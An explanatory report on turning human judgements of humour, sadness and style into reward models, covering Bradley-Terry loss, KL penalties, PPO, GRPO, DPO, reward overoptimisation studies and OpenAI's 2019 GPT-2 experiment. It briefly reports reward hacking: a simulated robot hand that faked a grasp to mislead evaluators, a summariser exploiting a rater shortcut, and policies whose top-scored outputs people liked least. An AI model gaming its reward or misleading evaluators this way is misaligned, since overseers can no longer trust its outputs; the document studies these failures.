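# Turning human judgements of humour, sadness and other qualities of writing into a reward for language models

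## How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can judge but cannot define precisely. People compare samples of the model's writing, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions supply a score that guides further training. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used this method, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Claude, Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the models whose developers have used it since. Those developers wanted good answers in general, but the same method can target a narrower quality, such as how funny a joke is or how sad a story is.

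For example, a language model might be trained to write funnier cartoon captions. The model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write a caption, a program gives the model a description of the cartoon as a prompt, then repeatedly draws a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draws are random, a second run usually gives a different caption. The probability of a whole caption is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training that makes outputs with higher reward more likely.

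Training needs a reward function, a rule that gives any text a number for training to raise. This rule is easy to write for a chess program because the rules of chess settle who won, but nobody has such a rule for captions. People could score every caption by hand, but training uses far too many of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with simulated robots and video games. They judged direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so they used a reward model, a neural network that learns from a limited number of human judgements and then scores new cases.

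For captions, the procedure runs like this:

1. The developers run the policy several times on each cartoon and keep the captions. Usually the policy has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate example texts.
2. Raters, the people whose judgements the developers collect, see two captions for the same cartoon and pick the funnier one.
3. The developers fit a reward model to those picks.
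4. They use its score to choose among new captions, or to train the policy.
5. Fresh raters, who took no part in step 2, compare captions from before and after without knowing which is which.

### Why raters compare

Step 2 could ask for marks out of ten, but raters use the scale differently, and the same rater's marks drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether the reward model should learn from comparisons or numerical totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

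Many projects collect ratings on a scale. According to Lambert, these are most often converted into pairs, so a caption rated 5 is marked as preferred to one rated 2, and the size of the gap is discarded. For Llama 2, Meta's developers tried to preserve the size of the gap by adding a margin to the training formula. They removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### From picks to scores

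The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one text. If the reward model gives two captions the scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(rater picks caption 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger lead brings it closer to 100%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who will win from the gap between two players' points.

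Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the first caption 69% of the time. Training needs a measure of how wrong that prediction was, and the standard one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the rater picks the first caption, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks the other one, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. A vote for the first caption slightly widens the gap between the two captions' scores, while a vote for the other narrows it with a bit more than twice the effect (the slopes of the two losses are 0.31 and 0.69 in size). If 69 raters in every 100 prefer the first caption, these effects cancel and the gap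 settles at 0.8.

The scores therefore measure how reliably raters choose one caption over another, not how hard they laugh. A caption that nearly everyone finds slightly better than its rival scores far above it, while one that half the raters love and the other half cannot stand may only tie. A single score also means nothing on its own, because adding 5 to every caption's score leaves the predictions unchanged. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards to average zero.

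The team also adjusted the formula to allow for rater error. A lead of 5 points implies that raters will pick the higher-scoring option 99.3% of the time, but people misread and misclick even when the choice is obvious. So the team assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

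To build the network, developers start from a copy of a language model, which already represents a lot about words and context, and add a small layer that outputs one number after the last token of the caption. They commonly train it on each comparison only once, because repeated passes tend to make it memorise particular captions.

### Choosing captions, or training the writer

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n, which requires no further training. The policy writes n candidate captions for a cartoon, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Each published caption therefore takes as much computing as writing n captions.

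Reinforcement learning moves the cost into training. The policy writes captions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring captions and lowers it for the rest. Left to run freely, this can take the policy a long way from ordinary writing, so developers usually add a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With π for the policy and π₀ for the frozen starting model, training tries to maximise

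average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

For a single caption, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π/π₀. A caption that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 2.3β from its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

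This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each caption a probability of

π₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

where r is the caption's reward and Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training reweights what the starting model would have written anyway. A caption with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

In this example, a cartoon has only three possible captions: a safe one, a wry one and a strange one. With β at 1, the weights before normalising are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which add up to 2.15. Dividing each weight by that total gives the fourth column below. The last column repeats the calculation with β at 0.25.

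| Caption | Starting probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Wry | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Strange | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

At β = 1 the policy still writes all three captions, but at β = 0.25 it writes the strange one 19 times out of 20. If the scores are right, the smaller β is clearly better, because it raises the average reward from 0.5 before training to 1.94, compared with 1.06 at β = 1.

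Now suppose the reward model is wrong about the strange caption, and raters would score it 0, the same as the safe one. By the raters' standard, the average score was 0.30 before training. Training raises it to 0.38 at β = 1 but lowers it to 0.05 at β = 0.25. The reward model's average is the same whether or not it is right about the strange caption, so nothing in the training run would reveal the mistake. A large β limits the damage if the score is bad but also gives up some of the benefit if it is good, so choosing β means deciding how far to trust the score.

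Best-of-n sampling is vulnerable to the same problem. With the starting probabilities above, keeping the highest-scoring of four captions selects the strange one 34% of the time, about as often as at β = 1, and keeping the highest-scoring of thirty selects it 96% of the time.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

A real model can write far more than three captions, and Z is a sum over all of them, which takes too much computation to calculate. In practice, algorithms therefore approach the solution in small steps. PPO and GRPO are the most important of these algorithms for the cases in this report. Both use an advantage, which is how much better a caption scored than the score expected from the policy.

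PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, estimates the expected score with an extra network called the value model, which is usually another language model. After each batch, the algorithm compares a token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote it, and a clipping rule ignores changes beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20%, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token from a good caption once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and stops pushing down the probability of a token from a bad caption once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each update, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the starting model.

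GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, does not use a value model, which saves a great deal of memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four captions with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Because of the division, scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages, even though such small differences may be noise when the score is an unreliable estimate of funniness. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for a related reason, at the risk of learning less from prompts where only one attempt in the group succeeds.

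He also notes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have turned to training on problems with checkable answers, and that many reasoning projects switch them off. This is a weak precedent for dropping the penalty when training a model to write captions. An arithmetic checker remains correct however much the policy changes during training, but a reward model for humour is trained only on captions shown to raters and may misjudge captions unlike them.

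Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy. Z cancels when one caption's reward is subtracted from another's, so if a policy is optimal for some set of rewards, the difference between two captions' rewards equals β times the difference between their log ratios, log(π/π₀). In the table, at β = 1, the strange caption went from 0.1 to 0.343, a log ratio of 1.23, and the wry one went from 0.3 to 0.379, a log ratio of 0.23. The difference of 1 equals the gap between their rewards.

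Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy, the starting model and the raters' picks:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Direct preference optimization trains the model to raise the probability of the captions that raters chose relative to those they rejected, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Developers can use a fixed set of comparisons, so the model doesn't need to generate text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

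It is less clear whether DPO sacrifices quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and matched or improved on earlier methods in summarisation and simple dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert, drawing on several more years of practice, writes that reinforcement learning still outperforms the simpler methods, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. For a small humour project with a fixed set of ratings, DPO's convenience may well be reason enough to choose it. But a team that wants to score and rank new captions from any source will usually still want a reward model.

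### Checking with fresh raters

A higher score after training shows only that the optimisation worked. Evidence that the captions are funnier has to come from people. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of blind comparisons in which raters pick the new caption over the old one.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first applied the method to prose style in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters that had supplied the training data. A win in such an evaluation shows that the model fits those raters, including their habits and shortcuts, but their picks may not have captured what the developers wanted.

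With 100 independent comparisons, chance alone moves a win rate by about 5 percentage points either way, so 58 wins out of 100 is weak evidence of an improvement. At the same rate, 580 wins out of 1,000 would be convincing.

### Where the method came from

In one of the two demonstrations that established the procedure, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot practised to increase the score the model gave it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand.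 *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, described the resulting flip as "a lot less elegant".

The same experiments exposed two weaknesses. First, when the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training, in tests with simulated raters, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies never ended. They fixed this by collecting more comparisons as the program's behaviour changed, which for captions means going back to step 2 with the new policy's jokes. Second, human evaluators could be misled. A simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI dealt with that case by adding visual cues that helped evaluators judge depth.

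In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They released 64,832 comparisons between summaries. They took unusual care with the raters, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

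Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written originals 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, managed 43%. Part of the improvement came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their results by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the summaries from a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter version to the originals about 65% of the time. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model took roughly 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time.

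The team then tested how strongly they could optimise against the reward model. Using an earlier version of it, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation helped. With more optimisation, raters liked the summaries less, and the reward model's predictions diverged from their actual preferences. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones that raters liked least.

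## Why humour and sadness are easy to recognise and hard to define

Raters and reward models are needed because nobody has a formula for funniness. This is partly because people cannot state the rules behind their own judgements and partly because existing theories of humour are too vague to calculate a score from. Even a formula that sorted existing jokes well might fail once a language model began writing jokes to score highly on it.

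### Knowing without being able to tell

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi described knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how they do it, and people recognise a mood in a face but can name the signs only vaguely. He also cited an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. If raters are like these subjects, a rule programmed from their explanations of why a caption is funny could be wrong.

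Polanyi thought the details of tacit knowledge need not stay hidden. Studies of movement, for example, can identify some of the muscle actions in a skill. So even if we recognise funniness through tacit knowledge, a formula for it might exist, and someone might find it.

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) separated features that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can point out, such as a poem's metre, from qualities that take taste to notice, such as being "moving", "somber" or "tragic". He accepted that these qualities depend on the plain features, since a poem is moving because of something in its words, but he argued that no set of plain features guarantees one. In his view intelligence is different, because once someone has mastered enough facts, followed enough difficult instructions and solved enough chess problems, nobody can deny that the person is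 intelligent. No such list guarantees that a poem is powerful, because a regular metre strengthens one poem and makes another monotonous. Plain features can only rule a quality out. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish.

Most readers will probably find the sentence "He kept paying her phone bill so that he could hear her greeting" sad. Changing the last three words to "read her messages" makes it sinister, although its length, grammar and subject hardly change.

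Sibley imagined a man without taste who studies many objects, works out some generalisations and often correctly identifies the delicate ones. He is still guessing, and "a slight change in an object might at any time unpredictably ruin his calculations". Similarly, a reward model that succeeds on captions like those it learned from may fail on altered ones.

One objection is that if a text's sadness depends on its words, some function must link the words to a given reader's verdict, and a large enough network could approximate it. Sibley argued that the obstacle was more than complexity, because the same feature can help one work and spoil another. His argument works well against adding up a list of features with fixed weights, but less well against a neural network, which can treat the same word differently in every context. Developers can also use a network that has no taste, provided its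 guesses are right often enough on the texts that the policy will write.

If people apply no rules, their verdicts might be arbitrary. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in 1982 with her consensual assessment technique. Judges familiar with a field independently rate a set of works, using their own sense of what is creative, and the researcher checks how far they agree. Amabile found substantial agreement. *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries, reports that researchers regard the technique as a "gold standard", although its reliability depends on choices of procedure.

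In a later application, 13 experts judged the creativity of 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders, and their ratings were highly consistent. A panel can be consistent even if its members often differ, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at only 0.4, the average of 13 judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.90 by the standard formula. The result is therefore good evidence that the judges shared a standard, but not that one judge's rating is reliable.

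Ratings also depend on who the judges are. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated 205 poems, the non-experts were inconsistent with one another and did not match the experts. For short stories, the two groups agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.71.

These were ratings of creativity, and it is less obvious that experts should decide whether a joke is funny. Raters seem to share some standard for jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite a collection of puns on which agreement was about 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining disagreement may be error, and some reflects real differences between audiences.

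### Theories of humour that a program cannot check

Warren, Barsky and McGraw (2020) counted more than 20 psychological theories of what makes things funny. To serve as a reward function, a theory would need a condition that a program could check and that only funny texts could meet. A condition that all funny texts meet would not be enough, because unfunny texts might meet it too, and training would favour them as well.

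According to incongruity theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* (2006) calls the leading approach, humour comes from something that does not fit, such as an ambiguity or a logical impossibility. In the incongruity-resolution version, the audience must also make it fit, as when a punchline reveals a second meaning in an earlier word. But a text can meet both conditions without being funny, as this one does: "The road was wet, though it had not rained for a month. A water main had burst."

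There is still evidence that incongruity matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes experiments in which Lambert Deckers asked people to lift a series of weights that looked the same. The first several weighed the same, and most people laughed when they then picked up one that was much heavier or lighter. In *What's So Funny About That?*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya discusses David Shoemaker's claim that being funny has no objective conditions at all, and replies that it is hard to find a convincing case of humour without some incongruity. Even if he is right, the burst water main shows that incongruity alone would not be a safe reward.

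A reward based on superiority theory could give high scores to sad stories. According to the theory, people laugh because they feel superior to someone else or to their own former selves, a feeling Thomas Hobbes called "sudden glory". Anyone who can read the sentence "At 54, Mr Hale still could not read the label on his daughter's medicine" has an advantage over Mr Hale, but few will laugh. Francis Hutcheson made the same objection in 1750, with the example of a gentleman who sees ragged beggars from his coach. The gentleman knows he is better off, yet he is more likely to weep than to laugh.

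Warren and colleagues conclude from hundreds of studies that people are amused when something seems wrong and acceptable at the same time, as the more recent benign violation theory holds. But "He parked across two spaces in an empty car park" describes a harmless breach of the rules and isn't very funny.

A defender could answer that readers of that sentence do not feel that anything is wrong. This may save the theory, but it makes the condition depend on the reader's reaction. To check it, a program would have to predict how people respond to the text, which is what a reward model is for. So even if the theory explains amusement well, a program could not use it as a formula.

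The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that 2,500 years of discussion have led to little consensus on what humour is. Tikhonov and Ivanov doubt that any universal definition would be enough to train and evaluate models. One attempt to calculate a humour reward from surprise and relevance did not make captions funnier.

### Counting sad words

Counting words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" can misjudge sadness, even though sadness seems easier than humour to detect with a shortcut. A word count would miss the sentence about the phone bill, which contains none of these words. It would also find three expressions of sadness in "I was devastated, inconsolable, in tears: the bakery had sold out of croissants", which reads as comedy.

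The phone-bill sentence relies on understatement. Readers infer that the woman has died or left, and that her recorded voice is all the man has of her. Counting words misses that inference and at best measures the sadness a text depicts, which can differ from the sadness a reader feels.

Counting sad words could still be useful for sorting a library, because stories about death and separation probably contain more of them than stories about picnics. Filing a few comedies as sad by mistake would do little harm. But if developers trained a language model to raise the count, it could fill every story with words like "tears" and "despair", and stories that have a high count without being sad would become its normal output instead of exceptions.

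### When the measure becomes the target

This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward models are much better measures than word counts, but the law applies to them too. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) reports that reward models typically predict at most 60–75% of the human preferences that developers set aside for testing. Some of the shortfall arises because raters disagree. If 69 out of 100 raters prefer one caption, no model can predict more than 69 of their picks. The larger concern is that the test texts resemble the training texts, while optimisation may lead the policy to produce very different ones.

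Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in detail at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy's score, using either best-of-n or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

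The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human raters, but Gao and colleagues had enough measurements to fit curves to it. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. If R is the improvement in the gold score, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

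reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α represents the benefit of optimisation and β the loss that grows with distance. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

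For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can use the formula to find the number of candidates beyond which the gold score falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best of 4 captions has a gold score of 0.64 and the best of 148 scores 1.00, but the best of 60,000 scores only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully with 60,000.

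Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A caption with a proxy score 2 points above average then has a true score that is, on average, only 1 point above average. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but captions with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

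Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long. Similarly, a reward model for captions might learn to reward odd combinations because raters like them, and end up giving nonsense its highest scores.

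Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The widely used KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without it, so ending training early would have given the same result. The researchers warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

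Their models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem with DPO and similar newer methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

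Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

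√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Collecting more data raises this limit very slowly, by about 41% when going from 1,000 comparisons to a million. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments. Their proof is less relevant to captions, because it assumes that a comparison provides no information about texts outside the pair, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises to new texts.

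Aouad and colleagues used prompts on code, mathematics and many other topics, so their results don't show where the peak would be for jokes. Gao and colleagues pointed out that results from a gold model might not carry over to people, because reward models tend to resemble one another. A proxy may therefore match the gold model's judgements more closely than those of a human audience.

### Ratings are a proxy too

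Human ratings are themselves a proxy for what developers want. A rater may choose one of two captions because they are tired, recognise a reference or want to finish quickly. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment could not capture such errors, because they defined the gold model's scores as the truth.

The best reply is that developers can ask people again. A fixed formula for humour would give the same score to the thousandth caption about a duck as to the first. Raters can get bored with ducks and pick something else. Gao and colleagues estimated how much fresh comparisons would help reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same total distance in k rounds, training a new reward model each time, the final gold score rises by

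β × d × log k

With β at 0.25 and d at 2, four rounds would add about 0.69. This figure is calculated from the fitted curve, not measured in an experiment, and assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also leaves the losses from random error unchanged.

Collecting more ratings helps when the reward model has misjudged what raters would choose, but not when the raters make the same mistake every time. If people working through hundreds of captions always favour the one that is quickest to understand, another thousand ratings under the same conditions will show the same preference. Developers would have to change the conditions, perhaps by shortening the sessions or by recruiting people who already choose to read cartoons.

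How serious this problem is depends on what "funny" means. The human evaluators who were fooled by a simulated robot hand had missed the fact that it was not holding the object. If nobody in an audience laughs at a joke under good conditions, it is much harder to say what they have missed. But Sibley believed that people with good eyesight and normal intelligence can fail to notice qualities that a work really has. If he was right about jokes and sad stories as well, developers may sometimes need to ask different people rather than the same people again.

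## Cheerful and vivid prose: OpenAI's 2019 experiment

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to continue passages of fiction in a more cheerful or more vivid style. They used 5,000 human choices per style, and raters preferred the trained models' writing to the starting model's nearly nine times out of ten. They had less success with summaries, where the model learned to exploit a shortcut that raters were taking.

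The project took longer than planned. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017 using LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, but that it did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished the work the following year while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2.

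### The task

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which the team first fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, it wrote the next 24, or roughly a sentence. The team cut each continuation at a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens so that it would look complete to raters. In training, a continuation with no full stop in that range received a fixed score of −1.

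The team hired raters through the data-labelling company Scale AI and showed them an excerpt with four possible continuations. For the cheerful style, raters had to "choose the most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. For the vivid style, they chose the most "vividly descriptive" one and counted only physical details. They also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled. Raters judged cheerfulness by the emotion depicted in the text and did not have to say whether a continuation made them happier.

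Offering four continuations instead of two meant that a rater could read the excerpt once and provide three preferences, since the chosen text beat three others. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to this case:

P(rater picks continuation 1) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

If all four continuations have the same score, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. If one scores 1 and the others score 0, its chance is 48%. The loss works the same way as it does for pairs.

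The team then trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty. The policy wrote 2 million continuations during training, whereas raters had seen only 20,000 (four for each of their 5,000 choices). The reward model therefore scored 100 continuations for every one that a rater had seen.

The team adjusted the strength of the penalty, β, during training, raising it whenever the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowering it whenever the divergence fell below it. The target was 10 for the cheerful style and 6 for the vivid one. At a divergence of 10, the trained policy typically gives its own continuations about 22,000 times the probability the starting model would, or about 1.5 times per token. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

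The raters judged only style, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

### Why raters chose instead of scoring

In an earlier version of the experiment, raters scored each continuation from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a choice, but the team ran into several problems.

Two good raters could rank the same texts in the same order but give them different scores. One might give three continuations 3, 5 and 9, and another 6, 7 and 8. The team had to convert the scores to a common scale, and the conversion was noisy. Scores also drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing policy. A sentence that scored 8 in the first week might score 6 after raters had seen hundreds of happier ones, and a reward model trained on both scores would receive contradictory labels.

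Scores also made careless work harder to detect. When many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, simple strategies could pass the quality checks. Someone who typed 7 every time would rarely be far from the right answer, whereas someone who clicked at random among four continuations would match it only a quarter of the time.

Choosing the best of four continuations does not show whether any of them is good, because a rater gives the same kind of label whether all four are gloomy or all four are cheerful. In tests on artificial tasks, though, the team found that comparisons were almost as useful for training as numerical scores.

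Scores can still help evaluate a finished model. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their summarisation models on comparisons, also asked raters to mark summaries out of 7. The larger model trained on human feedback got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries. A win rate would have shown which summaries raters preferred, but not how many they considered excellent.

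### How far the raters agreed

To measure agreement, Ziegler and colleagues had five raters answer some of the same questions, then had two researchers label a sample of 100. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same continuation or summary out of four.

| Who chose | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
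| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, apparently by mistake.

The labels could still be informative with an agreement rate of 38%. If each question has one favourite, and raters who miss it choose at random among the other three texts, then 38% agreement means that each rater picked the favourite about 56% of the time. On the same assumptions, the researchers picked it 78% of the time. Many of the choices were also close, because all four texts came from the same model.

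The table also helps distinguish carelessness from a difference in standards. If the raters had the same preferences as the researchers and were just less reliable, a rater and a researcher should agree on cheerful continuations about 47% of the time. They agreed 44% of the time, plus or minus 5 points, so the raters seem to have been looking for much the same thing as the researchers. For the Reddit summaries, the same calculation predicts 53% agreement, but the measured rate was only 38%. The raters agreed with one another about the summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, which suggests that the raters shared a different standard.

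To keep the labels even this consistent, Scale AI mixed in test questions on which trusted raters had already agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The 5,000 choices exclude these test questions and the discarded work, which together can easily outnumber the labels used in a short project. Votes that readers have already cast online are a cheaper source of labels.

### The results

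For the final evaluation, raters saw two continuations from each of two models and picked the best of the four. The team used 1,024 excerpts and took the majority choice of three raters on each. The table shows how often the first model in each row won.

| Comparison | Cheerful | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5,000 choices, against the starting model | 88% | 86% |
| Trained on 5,000 choices, against a policy trained on a review classifier | 77% | not tested |
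| Trained on 5,000 choices, against 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |

The paper's introduction gives a single figure of 86% for the comparison with the starting model. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives 88% and 86%, as in the table. Majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is for any one rater. If raters decide independently, an 88% majority result can arise when each prefers the trained model only 78% of the time, which is still a large improvement.

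Training on 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 brought no clear gain. The models trained on 20,000 won by no more than about 3 percentage points, a difference that chance alone can produce with 1,024 excerpts. Differences between training runs may matter more than this sampling error. The team had no estimate of that variation, so it left out error bars. It blamed bad luck in reinforcement learning when a model trained to write vividly from 2,500 choices performed poorly.

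The 77% result is the best evidence that the raters' choices were worth collecting. The rival policy learned from a ready-made and much cheaper measure of cheerfulness, a classifier that estimated whether an Amazon review was positive. In one excerpt, a woman, Ailia, stands and looks up at a man, Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it", which reads more like a hotel review than a story. The policy trained on human choices continued the scene with "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back".

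Later researchers have often gone back to classifiers because they are convenient. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on positive film reviews, they treated a sentiment classifier's scores as the truth and used it to label six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings. This is a sensible way to compare training algorithms, because anyone can calculate the true score exactly, but it does not show that people would find the writing happier.

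Even the human results have a weakness, because Scale AI supplied the raters for both training and evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice perilous and warned that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. They printed sample continuations so that readers could judge for themselves.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, later tried to rebuild the code with modern software and repeat the training. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports learning curves for both styles that were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code, although the company had to replace some lost or corrupted data. The curves track only the reward model's score, not raters' preferences.

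The rebuild also showed that the procedure can be fragile. The Adam optimiser, a standard component that sets the size of each change to the network, works slightly differently in the newer software and made larger changes early in training. With a bigger version of GPT-2, the KL divergence in one run that rewarded cheerful text reached 17.5, against a target of 6.

### Smiles, gestures and gibberish

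The printed samples suggest that the policy trained on human choices had learned to make characters smile. For the cheerful style, the paper shows three continuations from each model for each of three randomly chosen excerpts. Seven of the nine from the policy trained on human choices contain a smile, compared with two from the classifier's policy and none from the starting model. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police constable who is studying some papers. He smiles in all three continuations from the policy trained on human choices, and in one of them his eyes are also "twinkling".

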